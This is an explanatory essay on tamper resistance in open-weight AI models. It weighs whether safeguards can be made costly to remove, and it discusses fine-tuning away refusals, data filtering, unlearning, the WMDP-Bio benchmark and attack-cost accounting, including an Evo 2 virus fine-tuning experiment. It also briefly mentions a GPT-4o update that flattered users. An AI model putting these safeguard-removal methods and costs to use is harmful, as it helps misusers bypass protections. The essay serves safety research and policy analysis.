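# Tamper resistance in open-weight AI models: raising the cost of removing safeguards

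## Open-weight models, their safeguards and tampering

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Closed models such as Claude and Gemini stay on their developers' servers, and users reach them only through an app or a programming interface. Developers of both kinds add safeguards against harmful use, for instance by training a model to decline requests for help with a weapon. The developer of a closed model keeps control of its safeguards, but anyone who has an open-weight model's files can remove its safeguards by training it further. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives such tampering, and one way to measure it is by the cost of removing the safeguard.

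People often call these models "open source", but the term is imprecise. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that most developers release the weights without the training data or training code. The weights are enough for most purposes, good and bad. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and a university that could not afford to train such a model can study its internals.

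### How developers make a model

A language model is a large neural network, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts those numbers in small steps to improve the network's predictions. The model's knowledge and abilities are stored in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by training on trillions of them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it usable by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, and by applying reinforcement learning, which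 rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. The model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly at this stage.

Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model. People do this to adapt open-weight models to minority languages or legal drafting, and it is mathematically the same operation that the developer used to train the model to refuse requests.

### Counting the cost of training

The unit of training effort is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

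training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for those the rule counts only the active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists the model's training compute as 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that by 6 × 22 billion gives about 36 trillion tokens.

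As an invented example, consider a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of text. The rule gives 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 120,000 exaFLOP (one exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOP). If a GPU, the kind of chip used for training, sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second (1.44 exaFLOP per hour) and rents for $2 an hour, the whole run takes about 83,000 GPU-hours and costs roughly $167,000.

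Fine-tuning the finished model on 10 million tokens takes 0.6 exaFLOP, which is 25 minutes on one chip and costs less than a dollar. The original training run took 200,000 times as much compute because it used 200,000 times as many tokens.

Actual costs are higher at both ends. Chips often run less efficiently than assumed here, and a large model needs many of them just to fit in memory. The calculation also leaves out staff, data and failed attempts. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

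### Why release is permanent

A company can undo a mistaken release of a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with OpenAI's release of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have reversed. That model had more than three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face alone.

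A hosting site can delete its copy of a model. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle to casual misusers, but anyone who already has the files can keep them and pass them on. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open-weight models.

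A developer also loses oversight of a model when it releases the weights. The developer of a closed model can see requests, notice a user who keeps probing for help with an attack, and close the account. When a model runs on someone else's computer, the developer sees none of this and usually cannot trace misuse to its source. It also learns little about how well its safeguards work in practice, so the decision to release has to rest mostly on tests done beforehand.

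### Three kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards, such as filters, are separate from the model. A typical filter is a program that reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Filters suit closed models well because every request passes through the developer's servers. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights too, but the user then decides whether to run them. Casper and colleagues call these filters trivial to disable, and removing one doesn't require any further training of the model.

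Trained behaviour, such as refusal, is part of the weights, so a user can't leave it out. But the training changes how the model uses its knowledge and leaves most of that knowledge in place. A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous virus may still hold everything it read about that virus, so an attacker only has to change the behaviour. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's refusals.

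The remaining approach is to ensure that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, which developers can attempt in two ways. Pretraining data filtering removes dangerous material from the text before the model is trained on it. Unlearning tries to train the knowledge out of a model that already has it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this approach is attractive because a user who gets past the model's refusals still obtains little dangerous knowledge. An attacker must find suitable data and train the model on it to supply the missing knowledge.

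Filtering and unlearning have the same goal, but there is reason to expect filtering to work better. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. They also find that filtering gives more durable protection when it covers a whole scientific or engineering domain. It is much less effective against simple tendencies, such as toxic language, or narrow topics.

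Removing dangerous knowledge from a model also hinders honest users, because a vaccine researcher loses access to the same information as a terrorist. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and the full model to approved specialists. An open-weight developer could do this only by keeping the full model closed.

### WMDP-Bio, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

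The direct way to test whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge would be to ask it how to make a biological weapon and mark the answer, but making such a test public would amount to publishing instructions. WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions, avoids this problem. It is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues released and which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity.

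The questions fall between textbook biology, which a model should retain, and weapon-making instructions, which are too dangerous to publish. They cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, on the theory that a model that cannot answer them will also lack the dangerous knowledge. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information. Each question has four answer options, so random guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues also tested models on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam, to check that unlearning had not damaged the rest of their knowledge.

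Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP-Bio score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The first claim is less certain if somebody has deliberately trained the model to do badly on such questions. A score near 25% could then mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that it no longer shows up in the answers. Experimenters can find out by trying to bring it back. WMDP-Bio is therefore useful for measuring tamper resistance, because the safeguard lowers the score and experimenters can measure how much further training it takes to raise it again.

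### What counts as tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove or bypass a safeguard. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, 2025) contrasts it with input attacks, or "jailbreaks", in which a user words a request so that the model answers despite its training. Input attacks work on closed models too. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, but they can screen the data customers send, which they can't do when someone holds the weights.

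Fine-tuning is the main form of tampering, but other methods alter the signals inside the network while it runs. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing tamper resistance, counts an attack as successful only if the tampered model complies with more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. When the researchers dropped the second condition, some attacks produced models that agreed to almost anything but were too damaged to give much real help. Counting these attacks as successes would make tampering look easier than it is.

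### How things stand at the end of 2026

Removing the safeguards from a weak model does little harm, so the risk depends on how capable open-weight models have become. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they trailed closed models on 3 December 2026, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale of ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a score that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures cover only publicly available models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

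The lag looks somewhat longer in cybersecurity. AISI found in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, gives an October estimate of six to seven months, based on different tests. A model half a year behind is still very capable. In an experiment on the same list, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

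Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models and found at least one attack that worked on every one of them. The University of Waterloo's press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, slightly oversells the sample, because none of the models has more than about 8 billion parameters and five are variants of a single Llama model. Those five had special defences, which also failed. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's cyber tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

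At least one developer has tested how dangerous its open-weight model could become if someone tampered with it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time.

The largest models still have some protection because their size means that running and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute and expertise. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of frontier models lies mainly with well-resourced groups. But a single such group can tamper with a model and share the copy with everyone else.

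## The argument that safeguards can be made costly to remove but not permanent

Many researchers who work on tamper resistance do not expect to make safeguards permanent. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical defences "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". Tse and colleagues describe the aim as a safeguard whose removal takes an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. The argument behind this aim runs as follows:

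1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train them further in any way they like.
2. At worst, an attacker can discard the weights and train an equally capable model without the safeguard. Tampering therefore never needs to cost more than retraining.
3. So no safeguard holds against an attacker who can afford to retrain.
4. Many attackers cannot afford to retrain.
5. So developers should aim to make tampering expensive.

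Premises 1 to 3 are hard to dispute. Premise 5 needs more support than the other four give it.

### Where the argument comes from

People were rating defences by the effort needed to beat them long before language models existed. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles for computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, including the "work factor", which they borrowed from analysts of physical security. This principle is to compare the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing guesses at a terminal, at ten seconds each, needs up to 53 days to find it, while a computer trying a million passwords a second needs less than half a second.

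Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principle fitted computers imperfectly. Many protection mechanisms can't be attacked systematically, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or find a programmer's mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Tampering with open weights is partly like guessing a password, because fine-tuning is a systematic attack and anyone can calculate what a given run costs. But an attacker can also look for a cleverer method, and how long that will take is again hard to estimate. The cheapest attack known today is therefore only an upper limit on the cost of tampering, and the true cost may be far lower.

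Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, applied this thinking to AI models with public weights. The paper's subtitle begins "Increasing the Costs", and its goal is a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker "would rather start from scratch". Henderson and colleagues measure how close a model comes to this in two ways. When examples of the harmful task are scarce, they compare scores:

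data advantage = best score from the released weights − best score from random weights

Random weights are those of a network before any training. Both sides get the same examples and the same budget of attempts. When examples are plentiful, even an untrained network may learn the task eventually, so they compare the compute needed to reach a given score:

compute saved = compute needed from random weights − compute needed from the released weights

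If either number is zero or less, having the weights gives the attacker no benefit of that kind. A compute saving of zero means that tampering takes as much compute as starting from scratch, which is the limit in premise 2.

They tested only the data measure, on a very small language model. They used guessing a person's gender from a professional biography as a stand-in for a harmful task, and wanted the model to remain good at identifying the person's profession. They changed all the pronouns to "they", because otherwise even an untrained network could learn the task from ten examples. At each step, their training method simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, then adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning works badly. They then attacked the finished model with 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings and did about as badly at guessing gender as if they had started from random weights. The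 model still identified professions well. An older method, which strips out the gender information without simulating an attack, gave no protection.

So the goal is reachable for one narrow task on a tiny model. For a large model, "from scratch" could mean several things, and how costly tampering looks depends on which meaning a researcher picks.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, formally defines the difference between a permanent safeguard and a costly one. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, f, and the highest acceptable value, φ. M[t] is the protected model after an attacker has trained it for t steps on harmful data D.

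- **Strong resistance:** f(M[t], D) ≤ φ for every t. No amount of training makes the model harmful.
- **Weak resistance:** f(M[t], D) ≤ φ only up to some number of steps. The defender tries to push that number beyond what the attacker can afford.

In these terms, premises 1 to 3 rule out strong resistance and leave weak resistance as the thing to work on.

The paper adds three conditions to rule out useless forms of resistance. The protected model must still do harmless tasks about as well as before, since a defender could otherwise achieve resistance by making the model useless. The defence must also work against harmful data that the defender has never seen. Ideally, the model can still learn harmless tasks at about the normal speed. This last condition is optional, but a defence that slows all fine-tuning removes much of the reason for releasing weights and gives honest users a motive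 to break the defence.

The goal can also be stated as a length of time. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), which concerns image generators, proposes that a developer choose a period, such as 20 years, and require that a given attacker need at least that long to succeed. This includes the time to adapt the model and the time to generate and check images until one meets the attacker's aim. For open weights, the paper says adaptation should take up nearly all of the period, which it treats as equivalent to an effort like training from scratch. At present, adaptation takes less than an hour on cheaply rented chips. A limit in years means little unless it also specifies the attacker's hardware, because a training run of 83,000 GPU-hours takes over nine years on one chip but three and a half days on a thousand.

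### Premise 1: anyone with the weights can train them

A developer might try to get around this premise by locking the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) mentions Deep-Lock, which encrypts a model's parameters so that only people with a key can modify the model, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* names it as a possible route to strong resistance. But a person who runs a model on their own machine needs usable weights there, and usable weights can be copied and trained.

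A safeguard may work if it also controls who can run the model, but the model is then no longer open-weight in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues make this point about hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure chips, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. With homomorphic encryption, a developer could publish an encrypted model and keep control of the inputs. Current versions can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while leading language models have hundreds of billions or more.

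Another option is to leave the weights readable but make them harder to train. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a way to rescale parts of a network to slow further training without changing its answers. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough about this kind of defence can restore fast training by enlarging the model, with only a linear increase in size. They know of no method that definitively prevents people from training open weights, so premise 1 stands.

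### Premise 2: retraining sets a ceiling

An attacker who can't easily remove a safeguard by fine-tuning has options short of training a new model. Henderson and colleagues note that an attacker can reset parts of the network to random values and train those parts again. The more they reset, the more of the original training they have to repeat, up to retraining the whole model from scratch.

For many attackers, the ceiling is lower than the cost of retraining because they can get the same ability elsewhere. Henderson and colleagues point out that restrictions on one model achieve little if an equally capable model is freely available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists other ways to get a substitute, including theft, leaks, access bought through intermediaries, and distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

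The cost of retraining is only an upper limit, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to expect that even the best defence will fall well below it. Most pretraining text is irrelevant to any particular misuse, so an attacker needs to train only on the relevant part.

The invented model described earlier, with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, costs roughly $167,000 to train. Suppose that a thousandth of the text, 2 billion tokens, concerns a dangerous subject, and that the developer left all of it out. An attacker who has that text and trains the model on it once would pay about $167 for chip time. The attack would cost much more only if the attacker lacked the text, needed many passes through it, or faced a safeguard that made the subject harder to learn than it would have been in ordinary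 training.

Nobody has shown that a defence for a large model can do this, or proved that it can't. Premise 2 allows the cost of removing the best possible safeguard to be half the cost of training a new model, or a ten-thousandth of it.

### Premise 3: no safeguard is permanent

Casper and colleagues remark that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, but this does not mean that safeguards are easy to remove. Exhaustive search can likewise break any password eventually, but longer passwords take far more time. A computer that makes a million guesses a second breaks a four-letter password in under a second, but needs up to two million years for one of fourteen random letters.

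Someone worried about faster computers can lengthen a password, and each added letter multiplies the work of guessing it by 26. The developer of an open-weight model has no similar way to add protection once tampering takes as much work as retraining.

Existing safeguards are cheap to remove. Casper and colleagues say that even when a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Better methods could make removal more expensive.

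Nor does "not permanent" mean "worthless". Commey's model of release decisions is useful here because it grants the attacker almost everything. It compares two open releases of the same AI model, one with ordinary removable safeguards and one with almost none, and assumes that sophisticated attackers remove the safeguards and lose nothing. The safeguards still discourage some opportunistic misusers. They also get in the way of people doing legitimate security work. Ignoring one-time losses, the release with safeguards is better when:

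misuse deterred > defensive work hindered + other benefits lost

Commey fills in the model with illustrative values in arbitrary units. Opportunistic misuse causes 0.62 of harm a year, and the safeguards deter 62% of it, which prevents 0.38. They also reduce a defensive capability of 1.5 by 13%, which adds 0.20 of harm if each unit of capability prevents one unit of harm. Other benefits fall by 0.06, leaving a net benefit of about 0.13 a year. With Commey's allowance for irreversible losses included, the safeguards would still have a net benefit if they deterred only a little over a third of opportunistic misuse.

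The numbers are assumptions, so the model can only show that a removable safeguard might be worth having. The deterrence figure in particular could be far too high, because a safeguard deters an opportunist much less when somebody else has already removed it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models, including hundreds made from gpt-oss.

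### Premise 4: many attackers cannot afford to retrain

Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups, which are ordinary users who run what they download, skilled developers with a single machine and public tools, professional teams that can fine-tune a whole model, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. Only the last group could retrain a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users lack the skill or incentive even to remove safeguards, though it identifies highly motivated malicious actors as a continuing concern.

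*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* builds premise 4 into its definition of an attacker as someone with too little compute to train a language model from scratch. It leaves better-resourced attackers to compute governance, meaning policies that control access to large quantities of chips. That division of labour is sensible, but it means that researchers working on tamper resistance usually assume premise 4 without testing it.

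The premise is weaker for small models. A criminal group could afford $167,000 for the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model. The Effective Altruism Forum post puts the training cost of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, at roughly $10 million, which plenty of companies could afford. Training costs also fall over time, so a group that can't afford to train a model this year may be able to in a few years.

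### Premise 5: so cost is the right aim

Suppose that retraining a model costs $100 million and a new defence raises the cost of tampering from $20 to $2,000. Premises 1 to 4 all hold, and tampering costs a hundred times as much as before, but the defence stops hardly anyone who is serious about causing harm. The Effective Altruism Forum post similarly argues that a group able to pay for laboratory work on biological weapons may not be put off by another $10,000.

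Premise 5 therefore follows only with the extra assumption that a defence can make removal too expensive for some attackers who matter. Casper and colleagues say it is not currently clear whether this is possible. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which reports one of the most durable safeguards so far, notes that a few thousand more steps of fine-tuning would add very little to an attacker's costs, and that the risk depends partly on the resources and goals of people the developer doesn't control. Compute may not be the main expense, though. *Deep Ignorance* cites a cost of more than $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and evaluations, which suggests that good data on a dangerous subject could cost far more than compute. Casper and colleagues consider that an open question too.

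Even a high cost of removing safeguards achieves little if every attacker who matters can pay it, as a government's weapons programme probably could, or if one attacker pays it and then gives the modified model to everyone else. In the second case, the developer has to make removal too expensive for the richest attacker who is willing to share, and the other attackers' budgets hardly matter.

Making safeguards harder to remove, but not permanent, is easier to defend as a goal when nobody is attacking. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a "security regime", in which motivated attackers try to defeat a defence, from a "safety regime", in which the concern is accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records doesn't want to weaken the model's refusals, but may do so by accident. A safeguard that survives a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning would help that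 company's users, even if a determined attacker could still remove it.

### The view that only a guarantee justifies release

One can accept that safeguards are never permanent and conclude that developers shouldn't release dangerous models at all. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* comes close to this when it says that "if its safety guards can easily be removed the model is fundamentally unsafe". The word "easily" leaves room for safeguards that are hard to remove, but a stricter critic would call the model unsafe if they can be removed at all. If the feared harm is a pandemic, a barrier that stops 99% of attackers would be a poor defence, because one success among thousands of attempts is enough and the developer can't take the model back afterwards.

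A common reply is that closed models come with no guarantee either. *Beyond the Binary* notes that even heavily protected closed models can be jailbroken, and Henderson and colleagues note that the weights of Meta's Llama leaked online even though the company had restricted access to them. Requiring a perfect safeguard would therefore rule out much more than open-weight release. But the reply is incomplete, because the developer of a closed model can respond to a jailbreak by changing the model or closing an account.

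A better reply is that a developer can come close to the guarantee without a permanent safeguard, by showing that the model would be acceptable with no safeguards. Tse and colleagues adopt this standard for full open release. They judge a model by the worst a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning, and count the risk as broadly acceptable only if it remains so for "uncensored" and maliciously fine-tuned versions. OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss on a similar test. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared the model with others then available, a standard that shifts as new models appear, and that it made the judgement without outside oversight. Those are faults in how the company applied the test, and an independent body could correct them.

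Under this standard, a model that is harmless without its safeguards needs no tamper resistance, so the dispute is only about models that would be dangerous without them. The critic is largely right about these models where a single success would be catastrophic, because a barrier would have to stop practically everyone. The case for making safeguards harder to remove is stronger for harms such as fraud, where the damage grows with the number of people who take part, so a barrier that keeps out most of them prevents most of the damage.

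### The danger of false confidence

A cost barrier could also make matters worse. A developer that believes a safeguard would cost $1 million to remove may release a model it would otherwise have kept closed. If removal actually costs $100, the public would have been safer without the safeguard, because the model would have stayed closed.

Past research gives this worry some support. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and stated that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Casper and colleagues, reviewing the field, found that defences are often claimed to resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attacked such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Tse and colleagues warn that evaluation methods can mislead reviewers into thinking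 safeguards are more durable than they are. Henderson and colleagues listed over-confidence among the risks of their own proposal.

These objections apply no more to raising the cost of removal than to any other aim. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms can lead to "false confidence in the system as a whole", and they worried most about mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat. By that reasoning, a safeguard advertised as permanent is more likely to mislead people than one described as costly to remove.

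A stated cost is also easier to check. An outsider can disprove a developer's claim that removing a safeguard costs at least $50,000 by doing it for $500, whereas it is unclear what would disprove a claim that says only that the model is "tamper-resistant". *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* asks researchers to start testing their own defences by stating the conditions under which they break and designing attacks that exploit full knowledge of how they work. But a failed attack shows only that one method didn't work within one budget, so a developer still has to plan for the possibility that someone will find a cheaper method after release.

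## What tampering costs and what retraining costs

A developer who says that a safeguard costs at least $50,000 to remove has to say what the $50,000 pays for. Researchers often report only the training run that finally worked, but an attacker has other expenses:

tampering cost = the run that works + the runs that fail + data + skilled labour + delay + repairing damage to the model

Most of these came up in a small experiment that Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. As a safeguard, the developers of Evo 2, an open DNA model, filtered the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, spent a weekend using the coding agent Claude Code to fine-tune the model on sequences from human-infecting viruses. Using the chips and the agent cost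 about $760 in total.

That figure excludes Lukosiute's time and covers only a partial recovery. The tampered model clearly got better at predicting the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on other, similar viruses was small enough to be chance. Lukosiute stopped the run while the model was still learning. There were also false starts, as one rented machine had too small a disk, and after the restart the agent repeated a mistake it had already fixed.

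Failed runs can easily cost more in total than the successful one. If each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of working, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average, so at $10 per run, one success costs an average of $200. Papers tend to leave out the cost of failed runs. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which builds image protection into open-weight image generators, reports about 71 hours of training on one graphics card and states that this excludes earlier exploratory runs. That figure is for building a defense, but an attack paper that reports only its best run also leaves out part of the total.

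Estimates of the effort needed to tamper with a model can be too low or too high. A researcher who tries fifty settings and reports only the easiest success leaves out the work a newcomer would have to do to find it. One who gives up after three settings may overstate the effort, because a fourth might have worked in minutes. Casper and colleagues point out that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), length and training algorithm. They add that the choice of data matters a great deal, and that nobody yet knows which combinations a tester can safely skip. Once somebody publishes settings that work, others can use them without repeating the search.

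Data is harder to price, because an attacker may pay far less for a dataset than it cost to make. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about $1 million of computing to train. The Protein Data Bank, the collection of structures it was trained on, took decades of laboratory work worth about $12 billion, and anyone can download it for free. In the Evo 2 experiment, the agent put together a dataset from public sources that was similar to one biologists had used for the same fine-tuning and deliberately kept private. So data is a serious expense only if neither the dataset nor the raw material for it is online.

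Labour is easy to count in hours and is often the largest cost. At an assumed $100 an hour, eight hours of Lukosiute's time would have cost more than the computing. Delay matters mainly to an attacker who has a deadline or might get caught. Renting more chips shortens the wait only up to a point, because each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced.

The last item is damage to the model's other abilities. An attacker who restores a model's knowledge of viruses but ruins its grasp of ordinary biology has to repair that damage with further training. Damage matters only if it affects abilities the dangerous task needs, because the attacker can still use the original model for everything else.

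### Why the number of steps is a poor measure

Researchers usually report tamper resistance as the number of fine-tuning steps that a safeguard survives. A step is one update of the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of text. The compute rule given earlier, applied to fine-tuning, becomes:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × steps × tokens per step

The number of training steps is only one of several factors in the cost of an attack. A thousand steps of 2,000 tokens each on a model with 1 billion parameters need 0.012 exaFLOP, or about two cents of chip time at the prices assumed earlier. A thousand steps of 100,000 tokens each on a model with 100 billion parameters need 60 exaFLOP and cost about $83. Both attacks would appear in a paper as "1,000 steps", but the second costs 5,000 times as much as the first.

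The number of updates an attack needs can also change while the model's knowledge stays the same. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compares a model that had safety-oriented pretraining with one that did not. Under attack, the protected model typically took 150 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the training data, and the unprotected one took 125. Rescaling the unprotected model's parameters, which removed no knowledge, raised its count to 225, making it the most resistant of the four versions by this measure. The rescaled protected model took 125.

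An attacker isn't bound by the tester's settings, either. Larger batches or a higher learning rate may do the same work in fewer steps.

Even an accurate step count measures something that adds little to an attacker's costs. *Deep Ignorance* notes that extra steps are cheap for anyone already equipped to run a few. Suppose that setting up an attack on the 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes ten hours of skilled work, worth $1,000, and that each step uses 32,000 tokens. A hundred steps then cost 27 cents, and ten thousand cost about $27. A safeguard that takes ten thousand steps to remove is a hundred times as durable by the usual measure as one that takes a hundred, but removing it costs the attacker less than 3% more in total.

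Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as rival measures and say that existing test toolkits have not standardized on one. A total in dollars is imperfect because prices change and attackers pay different wages, but readers can recalculate it if the hours, tokens and compute are listed separately.

### A fraction of what?

A bare dollar figure doesn't tell a developer how close a safeguard comes to the best possible one. For that, researchers can use the cost fraction:

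cost fraction = tampering cost ÷ retraining cost

A fraction of 1 means that tampering costs the attacker as much as training an equally capable model without the safeguard. The denominator is ambiguous because "retraining" could mean several things. The table compares a $100 attack on the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model with four alternatives. It assumes that a stronger model's answers cost $10 per million tokens, and it excludes labour costs.

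| What the attacker could do instead | Cost | Cost fraction of the $100 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Train a similar model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens | $167,000 | 0.06% |
| Teach another open model the missing subject from 2 billion tokens of text | $167 | 60% |
| Train another open model on 50 million tokens of a stronger model's answers | about $500 | 20% |
| Download an equally able model that has no safeguard | about $1 | 10,000% |

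The same safeguard looks weak by one measure and strong by another. A developer could accurately report only the 60% figure without revealing that the safeguard costs about as much to remove as a pair of shoes.

Training from scratch is the usual baseline and the least informative, since an attacker needs so little of what a pretraining run covers.

For a model whose safeguard is that it never learned a subject, it is better to compare the cost of tampering with the cost of teaching that subject to an ordinary model that lacks it. If the developer only filtered the subject out of the training data, the attack is that same teaching, so the first cost divided by the second should be near 1. A higher fraction would mean that the model is harder to teach the subject than an ordinary model that lacks it. That would be a real achievement in tamper resistance, but an attacker could avoid the difficulty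 by starting from a different open model.

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* excludes distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, from its tests on the grounds that no defence built into a model's weights can in principle withstand it. Distillation can transfer only what the guarded model's answers still reveal, so a copy can't learn about a virus from a model that contains no information about it. The attacker would need a different teacher model that has the information and will provide it, and developers of closed models try to prevent their models from being used this way. This limit matters less for safeguards on behaviour, because the guarded model's answers still reveal its abilities.

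Attackers will take whichever route is cheapest, so the ceiling on what a safeguard can make them pay is the lowest figure in the cost column. In symbols:

cost of getting the ability = min(tampering cost, scratch, missing subject, distillation, download)

Raising the tampering cost beyond the smallest of the other four has no further effect.

### A perfect safeguard that protects nobody

If a laboratory spends $100 million training a model and its safeguard costs $100 million to remove, the safeguard's cost fraction (the cost of removing it divided by the cost of training the model from scratch) is 1. This is the highest meaningful value, and no existing method comes close to it.

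If another company has already released a free model, B, that is just as capable as A but has no safeguards, everyone who wants to misuse A will download B instead. A's safeguard will then prevent no deliberate misuse, even if it works as designed.

This conclusion depends on how capable B is and whether it exists at all. If B is somewhat less capable than A, the safeguard still protects the difference between them, which could be large or trivial. If B doesn't exist, the attacker faces the full $100 million cost, at least until someone releases a comparable model. That model could come from a rival company, or it could be a copy of A that one rich attacker has stripped of its safeguards and uploaded.

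Evo 2 is one such case. Righetti and colleagues published their result partly because other public models already outperformed the tampered Evo 2 at some of the tasks that matter for misuse. Paying $760 to tamper with Evo 2 was therefore not the cheapest way to get that level of ability. A more durable filter on Evo 2 would have made their experiment harder but done little to reduce the risk of misuse.

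The least guarded model of a given ability limits how much attackers must spend to get that ability without safeguards. This gives developers a reason to act together. If the developers of two comparable models each skip safeguards because the other model is a substitute, neither model will have any, whereas attackers would have to spend money removing safeguards if both models had them.

"Equally able" also has to mean equally able at the task the safeguards block. Two models can have the same score on a general exam while one is far better at virology. A developer who cites a substitute model should have compared the two on the dangerous subject, with the safeguards removed from both.

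### Knowledge has to be relearned, behaviour only redirected

Which of these alternatives matters depends heavily on what the safeguard does. If the safeguard was to filter the training data, the attacker has to supply the missing facts, and a large subject has many of them. A model trained to refuse still has the facts, so the attacker only has to make it willing to share them, and training on a modest number of examples can do that for every topic at once.

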